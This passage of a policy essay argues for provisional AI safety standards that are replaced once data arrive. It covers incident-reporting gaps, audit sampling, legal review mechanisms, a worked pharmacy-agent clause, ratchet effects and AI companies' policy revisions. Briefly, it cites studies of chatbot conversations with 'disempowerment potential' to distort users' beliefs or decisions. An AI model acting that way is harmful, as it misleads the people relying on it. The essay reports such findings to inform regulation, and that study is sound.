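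NHTSA's order does not require companies to supply mileage either, so crash rates can't be calculated from the reports alone. The agency also warns that carmakers differ in how much they learn about crashes. A carmaker whose cars transmit crash data automatically will report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Waymo's safety studies avoid much of this problem because the company knows how far its cars have driven.

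### What developers cannot see

A company that publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, lets anyone run a copy on their own computers. The company gets no record of the conversations, cannot force anyone to install a safer version, and may not recognise the model after others have modified it. Download counts are a poor substitute for exposure, because one copy might handle a million pharmacy orders while a thousand others sit unused.

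The organisation that deploys such a model should be mainly responsible for reporting. If a software firm builds the pharmacy agent on a downloaded model, the firm still has the order logs, and the authority can require it to submit the same data as any competitor. A reporting duty does not help when a person runs a model privately, for instance to write fraudulent messages. The victims may contact the police or their bank, but they seldom know which model wrote the message.

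Tracing harm back to a model is hard even for companies that keep control of their systems. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety policies of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's clearly described a way to trace output after it leaves the system. Other companies may have a way to trace output but not describe it publicly. In the pharmacy case, the model's developer has a record of the dose, the pharmacy has a record of what it dispensed, and a hospital has a record of the injury. Someone has to link the three records before the authority can count a harmed patient.

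Private conversations are another gap in incident reports. Some businesses pay for services that keep no logs, and people often discuss their health or relationships with a chatbot because they expect privacy. Harm from these conversations may also build up slowly. Gomez and colleagues call such slow harms *standing conditions* because they have no clear beginning and no single incident to report. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show signs of risk for serious conditions such as psychosis or mania.

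OpenAI's figure has a denominator, so it is more informative than a list of tragic cases. But it does not show how many people ChatGPT made ill, because some people with psychosis would use a chatbot anyway. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to compare similar people who use ChatGPT more and less, or test whether changing the model changes users' health.

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*. Companies would agree on categories of harm, establish a normal rate for each, and alert the authority when a rate rose beyond a set tolerance. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way. The method would detect a bad update quickly, but if a harm was already widespread when monitoring began, it could make an unacceptable rate seem normal, so the authority would also need an absolute limit.

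### Better sources of data

Adding usage totals to incident reports would be the easiest improvement. Companies that charge by the task already count tasks, and they use such counts to catch technical faults. Chen and colleagues describe a monitor that raises an alert when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. A company may regard its usage as a trade secret, but it can give the figures to a regulator in confidence. However, usage totals don't include failures that nobody reported. If the authority receives reports of only 5% of errors and divides them by the correct number of orders, the resulting error rate will look exact but be 20 times too low.

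Random sampling of logs deals with that problem. Trained reviewers check orders that the authority has chosen at random, whether or not anyone complained. The difficulty is that errors are rare. If a million orders contain 200 wrong doses, a random 10,000 will contain about two. The authority can do better by having software flag suspicious orders, checking many of those, and also checking a sample of the rest:

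estimated errors = errors found among flagged orders ÷ share of them checked + errors found among other orders ÷ share of them checked

Suppose the software flags 10,000 of a million orders. Reviewers check 1,000 flagged orders and find 15 wrong doses, then check 10,000 of the 990,000 unflagged orders and find one. The estimated total is 15 ÷ 0.1 + 1 ÷ 0.0101, or about 249 wrong doses. Checking only flagged orders would have given an estimate of 150. The other 99 are extrapolated from a single error, so the total is rough, but without the unflagged sample the authority could not estimate how many wrong doses the software misses.

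Gomez and colleagues describe a similar analysis by Anthropic of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe "disempowerment potential", roughly the potential to distort a person's beliefs or decisions, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This is much closer to a rate than anything in an incident database. But OpenAI and Anthropic measured different things, so nobody can use their figures to compare ChatGPT with Claude. Judging a conversation is also more subjective than checking a dose against a prescription.

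Sampling logs means reading records that people may want to keep private. Reviewers can work inside the company's secure system, with names removed, and send the authority only totals. Sidhu and colleagues warn, however, that attackers can sometimes identify people from the remaining details. A stronger method is to add a little random noise to each published total, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. Noise of about three either way hardly matters for a count of 600 wrong doses, but it could double or erase a count of three among children. The authority may therefore have to see exact figures for small groups and publish only broader ones.

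Surveys can reach people whose conversations no company can see, including users of downloaded models. The American government surveys households about crime for a similar reason, and in most recent years victims have told interviewers that the police heard about fewer than half of violent crimes. A survey would suit common harms, such as losing money after bad advice, but would be almost useless for the pharmacy agent. A survey of 10,000 patients with 12 orders each a year would cover 120,000 orders, and at 4 wrong doses per million orders we would expect about half a case. Patients may also not know they received the wrong dose.

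Insurance claims come from people with a financial reason to report. Claims data supported the finding that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers, and insurers can calculate a claim rate because they know how many policies they have sold. But claims take time to settle, and a policy that excludes AI produces no record of AI harm. Many people who suffer distress or discrimination have no insurance that would pay for it.

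Claims are also useful for estimating how many incidents other sources miss. Suppose pharmacies report 40 injured patients, insurers have claims from 60, and eight patients are on both lists. Pharmacies therefore reported 8 of the 60 people with claims, or 13%. If they reported other injured patients equally often, then:

total injured = 40 × 60 ÷ 8 = 300

Ecologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations. It requires the two lists to be independent, but badly injured patients are more likely to appear on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Even so, a total of "probably at least 300" is far more useful than a count of 40, and the authority can use the estimate to fill in the completeness field in the minimum dataset.

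Near-miss reports would help identify the causes of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted near-miss system for AI, whereas aviation has had one since 1976. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. NASA is a good recipient because it has no power to punish anyone. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA usually doesn't impose a penalty, though this protection excludes crimes and accidents.

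A similar scheme could protect a pharmacist who nearly handed over a wrong dose, or an engineer who noticed that an update had disabled a safety check. Both may otherwise have good reason to stay silent. But NASA cautions against using the number of reports to judge how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. A medicines authority could instead use near-miss reports to learn which faults exist, then check its random sample of orders to measure how often they occur.

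## How can the replacement be written into law?

Good data will not change a standard unless somebody has a duty to act on them. American road safety officials once ran a programme that measured what past highway safety rules had achieved. When researchers interviewed the staff, nobody knew of a case where the agency had used the results to adjust a rule. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) call this "learning without changing" in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*. They also found agencies that changed or scrapped rules without gathering any new facts about them.

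### What researchers have found

McCray and colleagues looked for American programmes that practised *planned adaptation*, meaning a prior commitment to re-examine a policy from scratch and a systematic effort to collect new evidence for that re-examination. They screened 32 federal initiatives and found five that qualified, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and human and animal nutrition. Another six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept its promise. Their search was informal, so they may have missed some programmes, but planned adaptation is clearly rare.

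The air quality programme is the most developed of the five. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common pollutants every five years. Scientists assess the new evidence somewhat independently of the officials who run air policy, and the officials then decide whether to change the limit. The EPA has often been late, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to act. Still, it has completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others.

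For soot and dust, the reviews also changed what the EPA measured. It first limited all airborne particles, then only those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later added a limit for those smaller than 2.5, because studies showed that small particles were the most strongly linked to illness. An AI regulator may also find that it has been measuring the wrong thing, so a replacement rule should allow it to redefine the harm as well as revise the limit.

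A scheduled review also gives people a reason to produce evidence. If everyone expects a rule to be permanent, few people will pay to find out whether it was right. Congress funded much more research on particle pollution than the EPA had requested, and directed it toward the coming reviews.

None of the agencies had been keen to bind itself in this way. McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons: reopening a rule can make an agency look weak and use up its small budget, and a rule that may soon be softened is hard to enforce. Companies may also prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that disrupts their plans. These worries are reasonable, but they are also a reason for the legislature to write the duty into the statute, because a regulator will probably not adopt one on its own.

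Bennear and Wiener's *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies* distinguishes rules that a regulator has to revise from rules that adjust themselves. A regulator has to revise the air quality limits, whereas a carbon market in the north-eastern United States automatically releases extra permits when their price reaches a set level. Self-adjusting rules adapt quickly but only in the ways their drafters foresaw, while a regulator is slower but can change much more. Bennear and Wiener would ask whether there are enough data to set the thresholds now. There won't be enough for the pharmacy agent at launch, but a legislature can already say how many orders should trigger the process of choosing a limit.

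Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that laws with a fixed end date suit newly recognised risks, because legislators can act in stages and learn from each stage before committing themselves. Sofia Ranchordás compared American, German and Dutch practice in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). She distinguishes *sunset clauses*, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, from *experimental laws*, under which a rule is tried on a limited group for a limited time and then evaluated. She thinks legislatures could use both more often without making the law unpredictable, as long as they announce the duration and the evaluation in advance.

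### Five instruments

| Instrument | Who has to act | What happens if nobody acts | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Legislature or regulator, to renew or replace the standard | The standard ends | Protection lapses, or legislators extend it without looking at the evidence |
| Mandatory review | Regulator, to study the standard and report | The standard stays | The review is late, or nobody acts on it |
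| Automatic numerical trigger | Whoever counts the events | The standard changes once the count reaches the set number | The number is wrong, or someone manipulates the count |
| Delegated power to amend | Regulator or minister | The standard stays | The regulator never uses the power, or uses it without good evidence |
| Interim rule with later comment | Regulator, to answer comments and issue a final rule | The interim rule stays | The interim rule becomes permanent |

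An expiry date forces a decision, but its effect depends on what expires. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. If a safety standard for AI expired in the same way, companies would benefit from every delay in replacing it, much as spaceflight companies benefit from the repeated extensions of their learning period. Putting the expiry date on a company's permission to sell is safer, because the company then also needs the new standard.

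Mandatory reviews are simple to write into law but easily neglected. Every American president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, find that progress has been slow, partly because of a mismatch between the goals of the reviews and the institutions that conduct them. A review clause works better if it also specifies what the reviewer must do afterward. Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, would require the reviewer either to propose specific changes or to justify keeping the rule as it is.

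An automatic trigger removes the opportunity for delay, but it can respond to chance. Suppose the law tightens the rules for the pharmacy agent whenever more than 18 wrong doses reach patients in a quarter with 3 million orders, which is a rate above 6 per million. If the agent's true rate is 4 per million, we would expect 12 wrong doses a quarter, and the Poisson distribution gives a 3.7% chance of more than 18. Over five years, or 20 quarters, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

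1 − (1 − 0.037)²⁰ = 0.53

An acceptable agent would therefore probably set off the trigger. This matters a lot if the trigger changes the law, but little if it only starts an investigation, as it does for airlines with a high rate of engine shutdowns.

A delegated power lets a regulator amend part of a law without going back to the legislature. It is fast, and it can deal with changes that no trigger was written to cover. But the regulator doesn't have to use the power, and one under pressure from companies or ministers can leave it unused for years.

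With an interim rule, the regulator acts first and asks for comments afterwards. American agencies can do this when they have good cause to skip the usual consultation. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined major rules issued this way and reported that agencies had failed to respond to the comments on about a third of them. *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, a law review article, proposes a stricter interim measure. The regulator would impose a moratorium on the technology while it organised experiments, then issue a rule based on the results. Companies would have a strong reason to want the final rule but, as with any ban, the regulator would have only small trials to learn from.

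### How trade law tests a "provisional" measure

The most developed legal test of whether a measure is really provisional comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health generally requires countries to base import restrictions on scientific evidence. Article 5.7 lets them act before the evidence is complete. In *Japan – Agricultural Products II* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body set out four conditions, all of which a country must meet:

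1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The country bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. The country seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. The country reviews the measure accordingly within a reasonable period of time.

To keep out the codling moth, a pest of fruit and nuts, Japan required exporters to show that their treatment killed the moth on each variety of a fruit, even if it already worked on other varieties. Japan defended this as a provisional measure. It lost because it had not looked for evidence on whether the variety made any difference, and had not reviewed the requirement in the four years since the agreement took effect. The Appellate Body did not say how long a reasonable period is, because that depends on the case, including how hard the information is to get. In this case,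 the information would have been fairly easy to get.

The European Union's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones shows how long a provisional measure can last. The EU lost a WTO case over the ban in 1998, and in 2003 it made the ban permanent for one hormone and provisional for five others. In 2008, a WTO panel ruled that there was enough evidence on the five to assess their risks. International bodies had already assessed them, and the panel thought only a "critical mass" of new evidence could reopen the question. The Appellate Body rejected that test as too strict but did not decide whether the ban met Article 5.7. The United States and the EU settled the dispute in 2009 with a deal on beef imports, and the provisional ban stayed in place.

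Article 5.7 has two features that an AI law could copy. It requires the authority to look for evidence, so a government cannot keep a provisional measure by failing to study it. It also makes the measure's status depend on whether the evidence is sufficient. In *Japan – Apples* (2003), the Appellate Body explained that evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk, and that scientific uncertainty alone does not make it insufficient. Under this test, the wording of the pharmacy standard would be provisional at launch but not after tens of millions of audited orders, even if experts still disagreed about some of the results.

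The "reasonable period" is a weak deadline because nobody can know in advance when it ends, and only another government can bring a complaint. A domestic law can set a date and let patients' groups go to court over it.

### The workplace limits of 1971

The United States once adopted hundreds of numerical safety limits in a hurry and then could not replace them. A 1970 law created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and let it adopt existing standards for two years without the usual consultation. In 1971 OSHA adopted limits on workers' exposure to about 400 substances. Most came from a list that a professional association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968.

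The shortcut gave workers some protection at once, but OSHA could use it only to adopt limits. To change a limit after the two years, OSHA had to go through full rulemaking, and in 1980 the Supreme Court added that it must first show a significant risk at existing levels of exposure. OSHA tried to catch up in 1989 with a single rule that tightened 212 limits and added 164 new ones. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. OSHA had relied largely on general methods for groups of substances, and the court held that it had to show for each substance that the risk was significant and the new limit feasible.

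OSHA went back to the limits of 1971, and most of them are still in force. The agency acknowledges on its website that many are outdated and do not adequately protect workers' health. It has replaced some of them one at a time, but the Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard. Meanwhile, the hygienists' association has kept revising its list, which it can do without anyone's approval.

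The court had a point, since employers should not have to pay for a limit that nobody has justified. But if a law makes the first standard easy to adopt and its replacement very hard, the first will usually stay in force. An AI statute should specify what proof the regulator needs for the replacement, and the required data should be able to supply it. For example, if one audit of order records covers ten similar pharmacy agents, the statute should let the regulator rely on that audit for all ten.

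### Replacement powers in AI law

AI laws contain several of these instruments. None of the provisions below makes a change compulsory when incidents reach a certain number or rate.

| Provision | What can change | Who decides | Role of incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 7 | The list of high-risk uses | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Commission must consider reports of harm |
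| AI Act, Article 51 | The computing threshold for models with "systemic risk" | The same | None specified; changes follow technical progress |
| AI Act, Article 112 | Any part of the Act | The Commission proposes; Parliament and the Council decide | Effects on health and safety are one ground for a proposal |
| EU code of practice | Its role as a way to show compliance | Standards bodies and the Commission, by producing a harmonised standard | None |
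| California's SB 53 | Definitions of the models and developers it covers | A state department recommends; the legislature decides | None specified |

Article 7 of the EU AI Act comes closest to providing for this replacement. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must take into account how widely people use the system and how much harm it has already caused, as shown, for example, in reports to national authorities. These are the two quantities needed to calculate a failure rate. But the article sets no level of harm at which the Commission must act, and adding a use to the list only brings it under Article 9's general wording on acceptable risk, without replacing that wording with a number.

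Article 7 lets the Commission remove high-risk uses as well as add them, on conditions that include not lowering the overall level of protection. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, mistakenly objects that the Commission can only add them.

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess the lists of high-risk systems and banned practices every year, and broader parts of the Act every four years. Schrepel, who compared eight EU digital laws, rates the AI Act among the better ones because it specifies what the reviews should examine. The subjects include the resources of national authorities, the penalties they have imposed, progress on technical standards and the number of small companies entering the market. The Commission could learn from these how well the Act is running, but not how often AI systems hurt people.

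Schrepel's larger complaint is that only the Commission can start a change in any of the eight laws. The AI Board, which represents the member states, can make recommendations, and national authorities and advisory bodies pass evidence up to the Commission. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*, argue that this network lacks a clear technical basis for passing on information at scale. Schrepel would let member states with at least 35% of the EU's population demand a review, and would make a review automatic when harmful incidents reach a set frequency. This would be a modest change, since the Commission could still leave the law alone after the review.

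*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also finds that prominent AI frameworks do not specify what information would lead to a change, but it is less critical of this. It suggests that open-ended standards may be preferable on balance because they let regulators respond to evidence that nobody thought to list. That is a good argument against making a numerical trigger the only route to change, but a weaker one against having a trigger at all, because without one nobody can tell when the regulator is late to act.

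The EU's code of practice is provisional in a different sense, because it stands in until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The code will therefore be replaced once that standard is finished, and the standard may or may not draw on experience of use. Finishing it may take a long time. According to Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, the Commission had yet to approve the sector-specific standards that companies need to put the wider Act into practice.

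California will produce two annual reports from 2027. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update SB 53's definitions, taking into account technical developments, scientific literature and accepted standards. The Office of Emergency Services must publish a summary of the serious incidents reported to it. The law does not require either body to use the other's work, and neither can change the statute. The legislature could add a sentence requiring the department to consider the incident summary and explain how it bears on its advice, which would add very little work.

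### Giving reasons for a change

In the United States, an agency that replaces a rule must be able to defend the change in court. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which concerned a 1977 rule requiring cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981, under a new president, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rescinded the rule before it took effect, arguing that carmakers would mostly install belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court held that an agency needs a reasoned explanation for dropping a rule, just as it does for adopting one. It must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. The Court pointed out that NHTSA had not even considered requiring airbags alone.

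A later case, *FCC v. Fox* (2009), clarified that the agency does not have to prove the new policy better than the old one. But if the agency relies on facts that contradict its earlier findings, it must give a more detailed explanation.

For a provisional standard this duty is mostly helpful. A regulator that said from the start which data it would use to decide whether to replace the standard, and then collected them, has most of its explanation ready. *Evidence-First Regulation* suggests that an agency should record, when it issues a rule, which of its assumptions it can estimate, which it has to learn from observation and which are value judgements. A court could then see which assumptions the new data were meant to settle. The duty also protects the public from a regulator that drops the standard because a new government dislikes it.

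*State Farm* binds only agencies, however, so Congress can repeal a standard without giving a reason. If a standard expires, the agency may have no decision to explain. Every adjustment is also slow, because the agency must build a record that will survive a lawsuit. Craig and Ruhl (2014) argue that administrative law has to change before agencies can adjust their measures as they learn. A legislature can avoid part of the problem by specifying the method of replacement in the statute, so that the regulator has to defend only its figures.

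### An illustrative clause

For the pharmacy agent, a replacement rule might read as follows:

> 1. When the agent handles repeat prescriptions, wrong doses shall reach patients no more often per million orders than in pharmacies that handle similar prescriptions without it. This applies separately to adults and children.
> 2. Each month the company shall report all orders and all known wrong doses, including those that pharmacists catch. The authority shall collect the same data from pharmacies without the agent, and may delay sales in some regions to keep a comparison possible. An independent auditor shall check random samples from both groups.
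> 3. When the auditor has certified 20 million orders with the agent and 20 million without it, the authority shall within six months replace paragraph 1 with a numerical limit. It may do so for adults first.
> 4. The limit shall be no higher than the audited rate in pharmacies without the agent. The authority shall publish its data and reasons, and may later raise or lower the limit by the same procedure.
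> 5. If the authority misses the six-month deadline, the audited rate in paragraph 4 becomes the limit until the authority sets another.
> 6. If the auditor has not certified enough orders four years after the first sale, the authority shall say why. If the company has withheld data, it may not supply new pharmacies until it delivers the data. If there have been too few orders, paragraph 1 applies for two more years, after which the authority shall set a limit using the data it has.
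> 7. The company's general duty to keep patients safe continues throughout.

Paragraph 1 is the comparative first standard, which the company meets at launch with a safety case.

The second paragraph covers human errors as thoroughly as the agent's, because the limit will be based on the human record. It also keeps some pharmacies without the agent for comparison. *Learning from Regulatory Experience*, advice from ACUS, the federal body that studies how American agencies work, calls variation "the key to agency learning" and notes that an agency can design a rule to produce it. One way is to start sales later in some regions, though patients there would wait longer for a system that may turn out to be safer.

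The figure of 20 million comes from the size of the difference that the authority wants to detect. Suppose the true rates are 4 wrong doses per million orders with the agent and 6 without it. In 10 million orders of each kind, we would expect 40 and 60 wrong doses. The standard error of the difference between two such counts is the square root of their sum:

(60 − 40) ÷ √(60 + 40) = 2.0

A result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to meet the usual 95% standard, so the authority would have about an even chance of detecting the improvement. With 20 million orders of each kind, the expected difference is 2.8 standard errors and the chance rises to about 80%. Children account for only 2% of orders, or 400,000 of the 20 million, so their limit will probably have to come later.

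Updates to the agent do not restart this count, because the ceiling in paragraph 4 depends on how often pharmacists make mistakes without the agent, and an update does not change that rate. The authority would still need separate data on the current version to judge whether that version complies.

Paragraphs 3 and 6 combine an amount of use with a deadline, while the FAA's ETOPS and powered-lift rules each have only one. The auditor, not the authority or the company, certifies that the count is complete. All five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified separate the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule.

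The ceiling in paragraph 4 allows the authority to choose a stricter limit if the data show that the agent can meet one, but not to accept more wrong doses than pharmacies already have. The authority can also correct the limit upwards if a later audit finds a higher human error rate. Companies may complain that they cannot plan around a changing limit. The IRGC (2018), an international body that studies how governments handle risk, accepts that regular revision can discourage investment, and stresses the need to balance adaptability against predictability. The clause is meant to strike this balance by fixing the method and the dates in advance, although nobody can know what the limit will be.

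Under paragraph 5, a default limit takes effect without a lawsuit even if the authority does nothing. By contrast, opponents of the EPA had to sue to get some air quality reviews started. The default limit would be rough, because at 6 wrong doses per million, 20 million orders without the agent would contain about 120 wrong doses, which gives a margin of error of roughly 18% either way. The authority can replace it with a more carefully chosen limit whenever it is ready.

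What happens when data are missing depends on who is responsible. Under the clause, a company that withholds data cannot supply its agent to more pharmacies, much as ETOPS kept airlines without engine data off the longer routes. Pharmacies that already use the agent can keep using it, because a sudden withdrawal could delay prescriptions for many patients. A company that already supplies most pharmacies might therefore accept the limit and continue to withhold its data, so the authority would also need the power to fine it or, with enough notice, end its licence.

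## Will the standard move in only one direction?

After the authority replaces the wording of the pharmacy standard with a number, it will revise that number as new data arrive. Several kinds of ratchet could push the revisions in one direction regardless of the data. The authority may tighten the limit each time a company does well, which gives companies a reason not to do too well. A law may forbid the authority from loosening a limit that was too strict from the start. Or the authority may keep moving the limit towards whatever companies already do, so that the standard gradually weakens.

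### When good results lead to harder targets

Economists noticed this problem in planned economies, where officials used a factory's output this year to set its target for the next. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled a factory that earns a reward for beating its target but then faces a more ambitious one. In the simplest version, the factory earns b for each unit above the target, and the planner raises the next target by a share λ of the excess. If the interest rate is r, one more unit of output this year is worth:

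b × r ÷ (r + λ)

If the interest rate is 10% and the planner adds half of any excess to the target, the factory gains only a sixth (0.1 ÷ 0.6) of the apparent reward, because harder targets in later years cancel the rest.

The illustrative clause for the pharmacy agent has this weakness because it lets the authority set a limit below the human error rate if the data show that the agent can meet it. Suppose the limit in year 1 is 6 wrong doses per million orders, and the agent handles 3 million orders a year with 5 wrong doses per million. The company could add an automatic second check that cuts the rate to 3 per million. After costs, the check would earn the company $1 million a year by reducing the compensation it pays and attracting new customers.

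The authority will set the limit for year 2 at whatever rate the agent achieves in year 1. If the company adds the check now, the limit falls to 3, exactly the agent's true rate, and chance alone would push the agent over it in about 41% of years. To stay safely below, the company would have to spend another $1.5 million on staff. If it waits a year, the limit falls only to 5, which the improved agent can easily meet. Counting a dollar next year as worth 90 cents today, the company compares:

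| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the check in year 1 | $1 million | −$0.5 million | $0.55 million |
| Wait until year 2 | 0 | $1 million | $0.9 million |

The company waits, and about six more wrong doses reach patients in year 1. More generally, it holds back an improvement when:

0.9 × next year's cost of the tighter limit > this year's gain from the improvement

Here 0.9 × $1.5 million is $1.35 million, which exceeds the gain of $1 million.

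The authority could promise not to use good results against the company, but the promise is hard to keep. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) starts from the fact that a firm usually knows more than the planner about what it can produce. Good results reveal some of that knowledge, and the planner is tempted to act on it.

Competition may discourage companies from holding back safety improvements. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran experiments in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Participants held back substantially without competition in the labour market, but hardly at all with it. Labour markets differ from safety regulation, but a company that can win customers by being safer also has more to lose by delaying improvements. Pharmacies would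 need published error rates to know which agent was safer.

### Laws that forbid loosening

The EU AI Act restricts how far the European Commission can relax parts of the Act by itself. *Article 6* exempts some systems from the high-risk rules even though the Act lists their use as high-risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The Commission may add exemptions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that the systems concerned pose no significant risk, but it must delete an exemption if similar evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Any such change "shall not decrease the overall level of protection" that the Act provides.

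*Article 7* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets a similar condition for taking a use off the high-risk list. The use must no longer pose significant risks, and its removal must not lower overall protection "under Union law". That phrase matters because another EU law might already cover the danger. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added a third such clause. The Commission can now lift some of the Act's duties for AI in regulated products where product law protects people at least as well, provided this does not reduce overall protection.

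These clauses allow some loosening. If ten years of data show that a listed use harms nobody, removing it from the list does not reduce protection. A rule that prevents very little harm at great expense is a harder case. The Commission must consider a system's benefits when it judges whether the risk is significant, but the separate ban on lowering protection has no exception for benefits. The articles also don't specify how to measure the overall level of protection, so a cautious official could treat almost any relaxation as a reduction.

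The main argument for such clauses is that they protect the standard from lobbying. They also reassure a company that has paid to meet a strict standard that officials won't later let a careless rival undercut it.

The argument against standards that can only be tightened is that a regulator writes its first standard when it knows least. If it can later correct only the requirements that were too lax, any that were too strict become permanent. A regulator that knows it can never loosen a rule may also hesitate to tighten it.

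Even random error can permanently lower the limit. Suppose the true human error rate stays at 6 per million, and the authority audits 20 million human-handled orders each time it reviews the limit. Each result will typically differ from the true rate by about 0.55 per million by chance. If the authority can lower the limit to match an audit but never raise it, the limit will stay at the lowest result. After ten audits, we would expect a limit of about 5.2 per million, even though pharmacists had not improved.

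A non-reduction clause does less damage if it protects people from harm rather than preserving the wording of a rule. If the FAA had been forbidden to increase the distance twin-engine airliners could fly from an airport, they would have had to stay within 60 minutes of one, however reliable their engines became. The FAA could have relaxed that limit as the data arrived if it had been forbidden only to increase the risk to passengers.

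The AI Act's clauses also bind only the Commission. Parliament and the Council can loosen the Act whenever they agree to. They did so in the Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties and narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI features that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger people. The Omnibus also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

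### The dispute over radiation

Since the 1970s, radiation protection has had a rule that tends to tighten. Under the principle "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, a nuclear plant must keep reducing workers' doses below the legal limit as far as is reasonable. Britain's ALARP principle places a similar duty on operators.

What counts as reasonable changes with technology. In guidance published in 2022, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission valued avoiding one person-rem (a dose of one rem to one person) at $5,200. A shield that saves workers 10 person-rem is therefore worth $52,000. A plant can reasonably do without the shield if it costs $100,000, but should install it if a new material cuts the price to $40,000.

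Critics think this rule makes nuclear power needlessly expensive. Jack Devanney argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that regulators treat any precaution as reasonable while the industry can still afford it, so each saving elsewhere pays for more protection and nuclear power never becomes cheap. Critics also dispute the rule's assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe level. If the body repairs the damage from very small doses, much of the spending on protection has no health benefit. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider both the assumption and the rule.

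Defenders reply that the word "reasonably" already limits the cost and that evidence for the assumption has grown. A 2023 study in the BMJ followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States and found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose even among people with low exposures.

Both sides have a point, because the rule works differently with a published price than without one. If the plant's managers compare the cost of each precaution with $5,200 per person-rem, they know when to stop, and they can drop a precaution that becomes too expensive. If inspectors simply expect this year's doses to be lower than last year's, there is no stopping point. An AI regulator that required companies to keep reducing risk would need to publish such a price. If that price were $100,000 per wrong dose prevented, the pharmacy company would have to adopt the check that costs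 $67,000 for each one but not the check that costs $1.7 million.

### When unusual results become normal

A limit can also loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened at NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets.

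The rings were designed on the assumption that hot gas would never damage them, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers investigated and concluded that the ring would have held even with worse damage, and that a second ring was there as a backup. They classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with similar damage, they stopped seeing it as a departure from the design, and they came to accept more serious damage too. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers overruled them.

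Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. She found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, though many people had blamed them for breaking the rules to keep to the schedule. Each decision looked sensible compared with the one before, and few people compared it with the original design.

The pharmacy authority could make the same mistake. If the agent's rate rises to 7 per million, an investigation may find that no patient suffered lasting injury, and the authority may accept 7 for the time being. A rise to 8 the following year will then look small.

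### How AI companies have revised their policies

AI companies' safety policies are a good place to look for drift, since the companies both write and apply them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from an organisation that tests AI models, found that all 12 of the published policies it compared provided for updates. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, which have gone in both directions:

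| Date | Stricter or more open | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | Dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
| May 2025 | | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves its security must stop |
| February 2026 | Began publishing safety goals and detailed risk reports, some with outside review | Stopped promising to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever rivals do |
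| April 2026 | Let its oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | |
| July 2026 | Required itself to disclose when it removes material from public risk reports | Required full reports to go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

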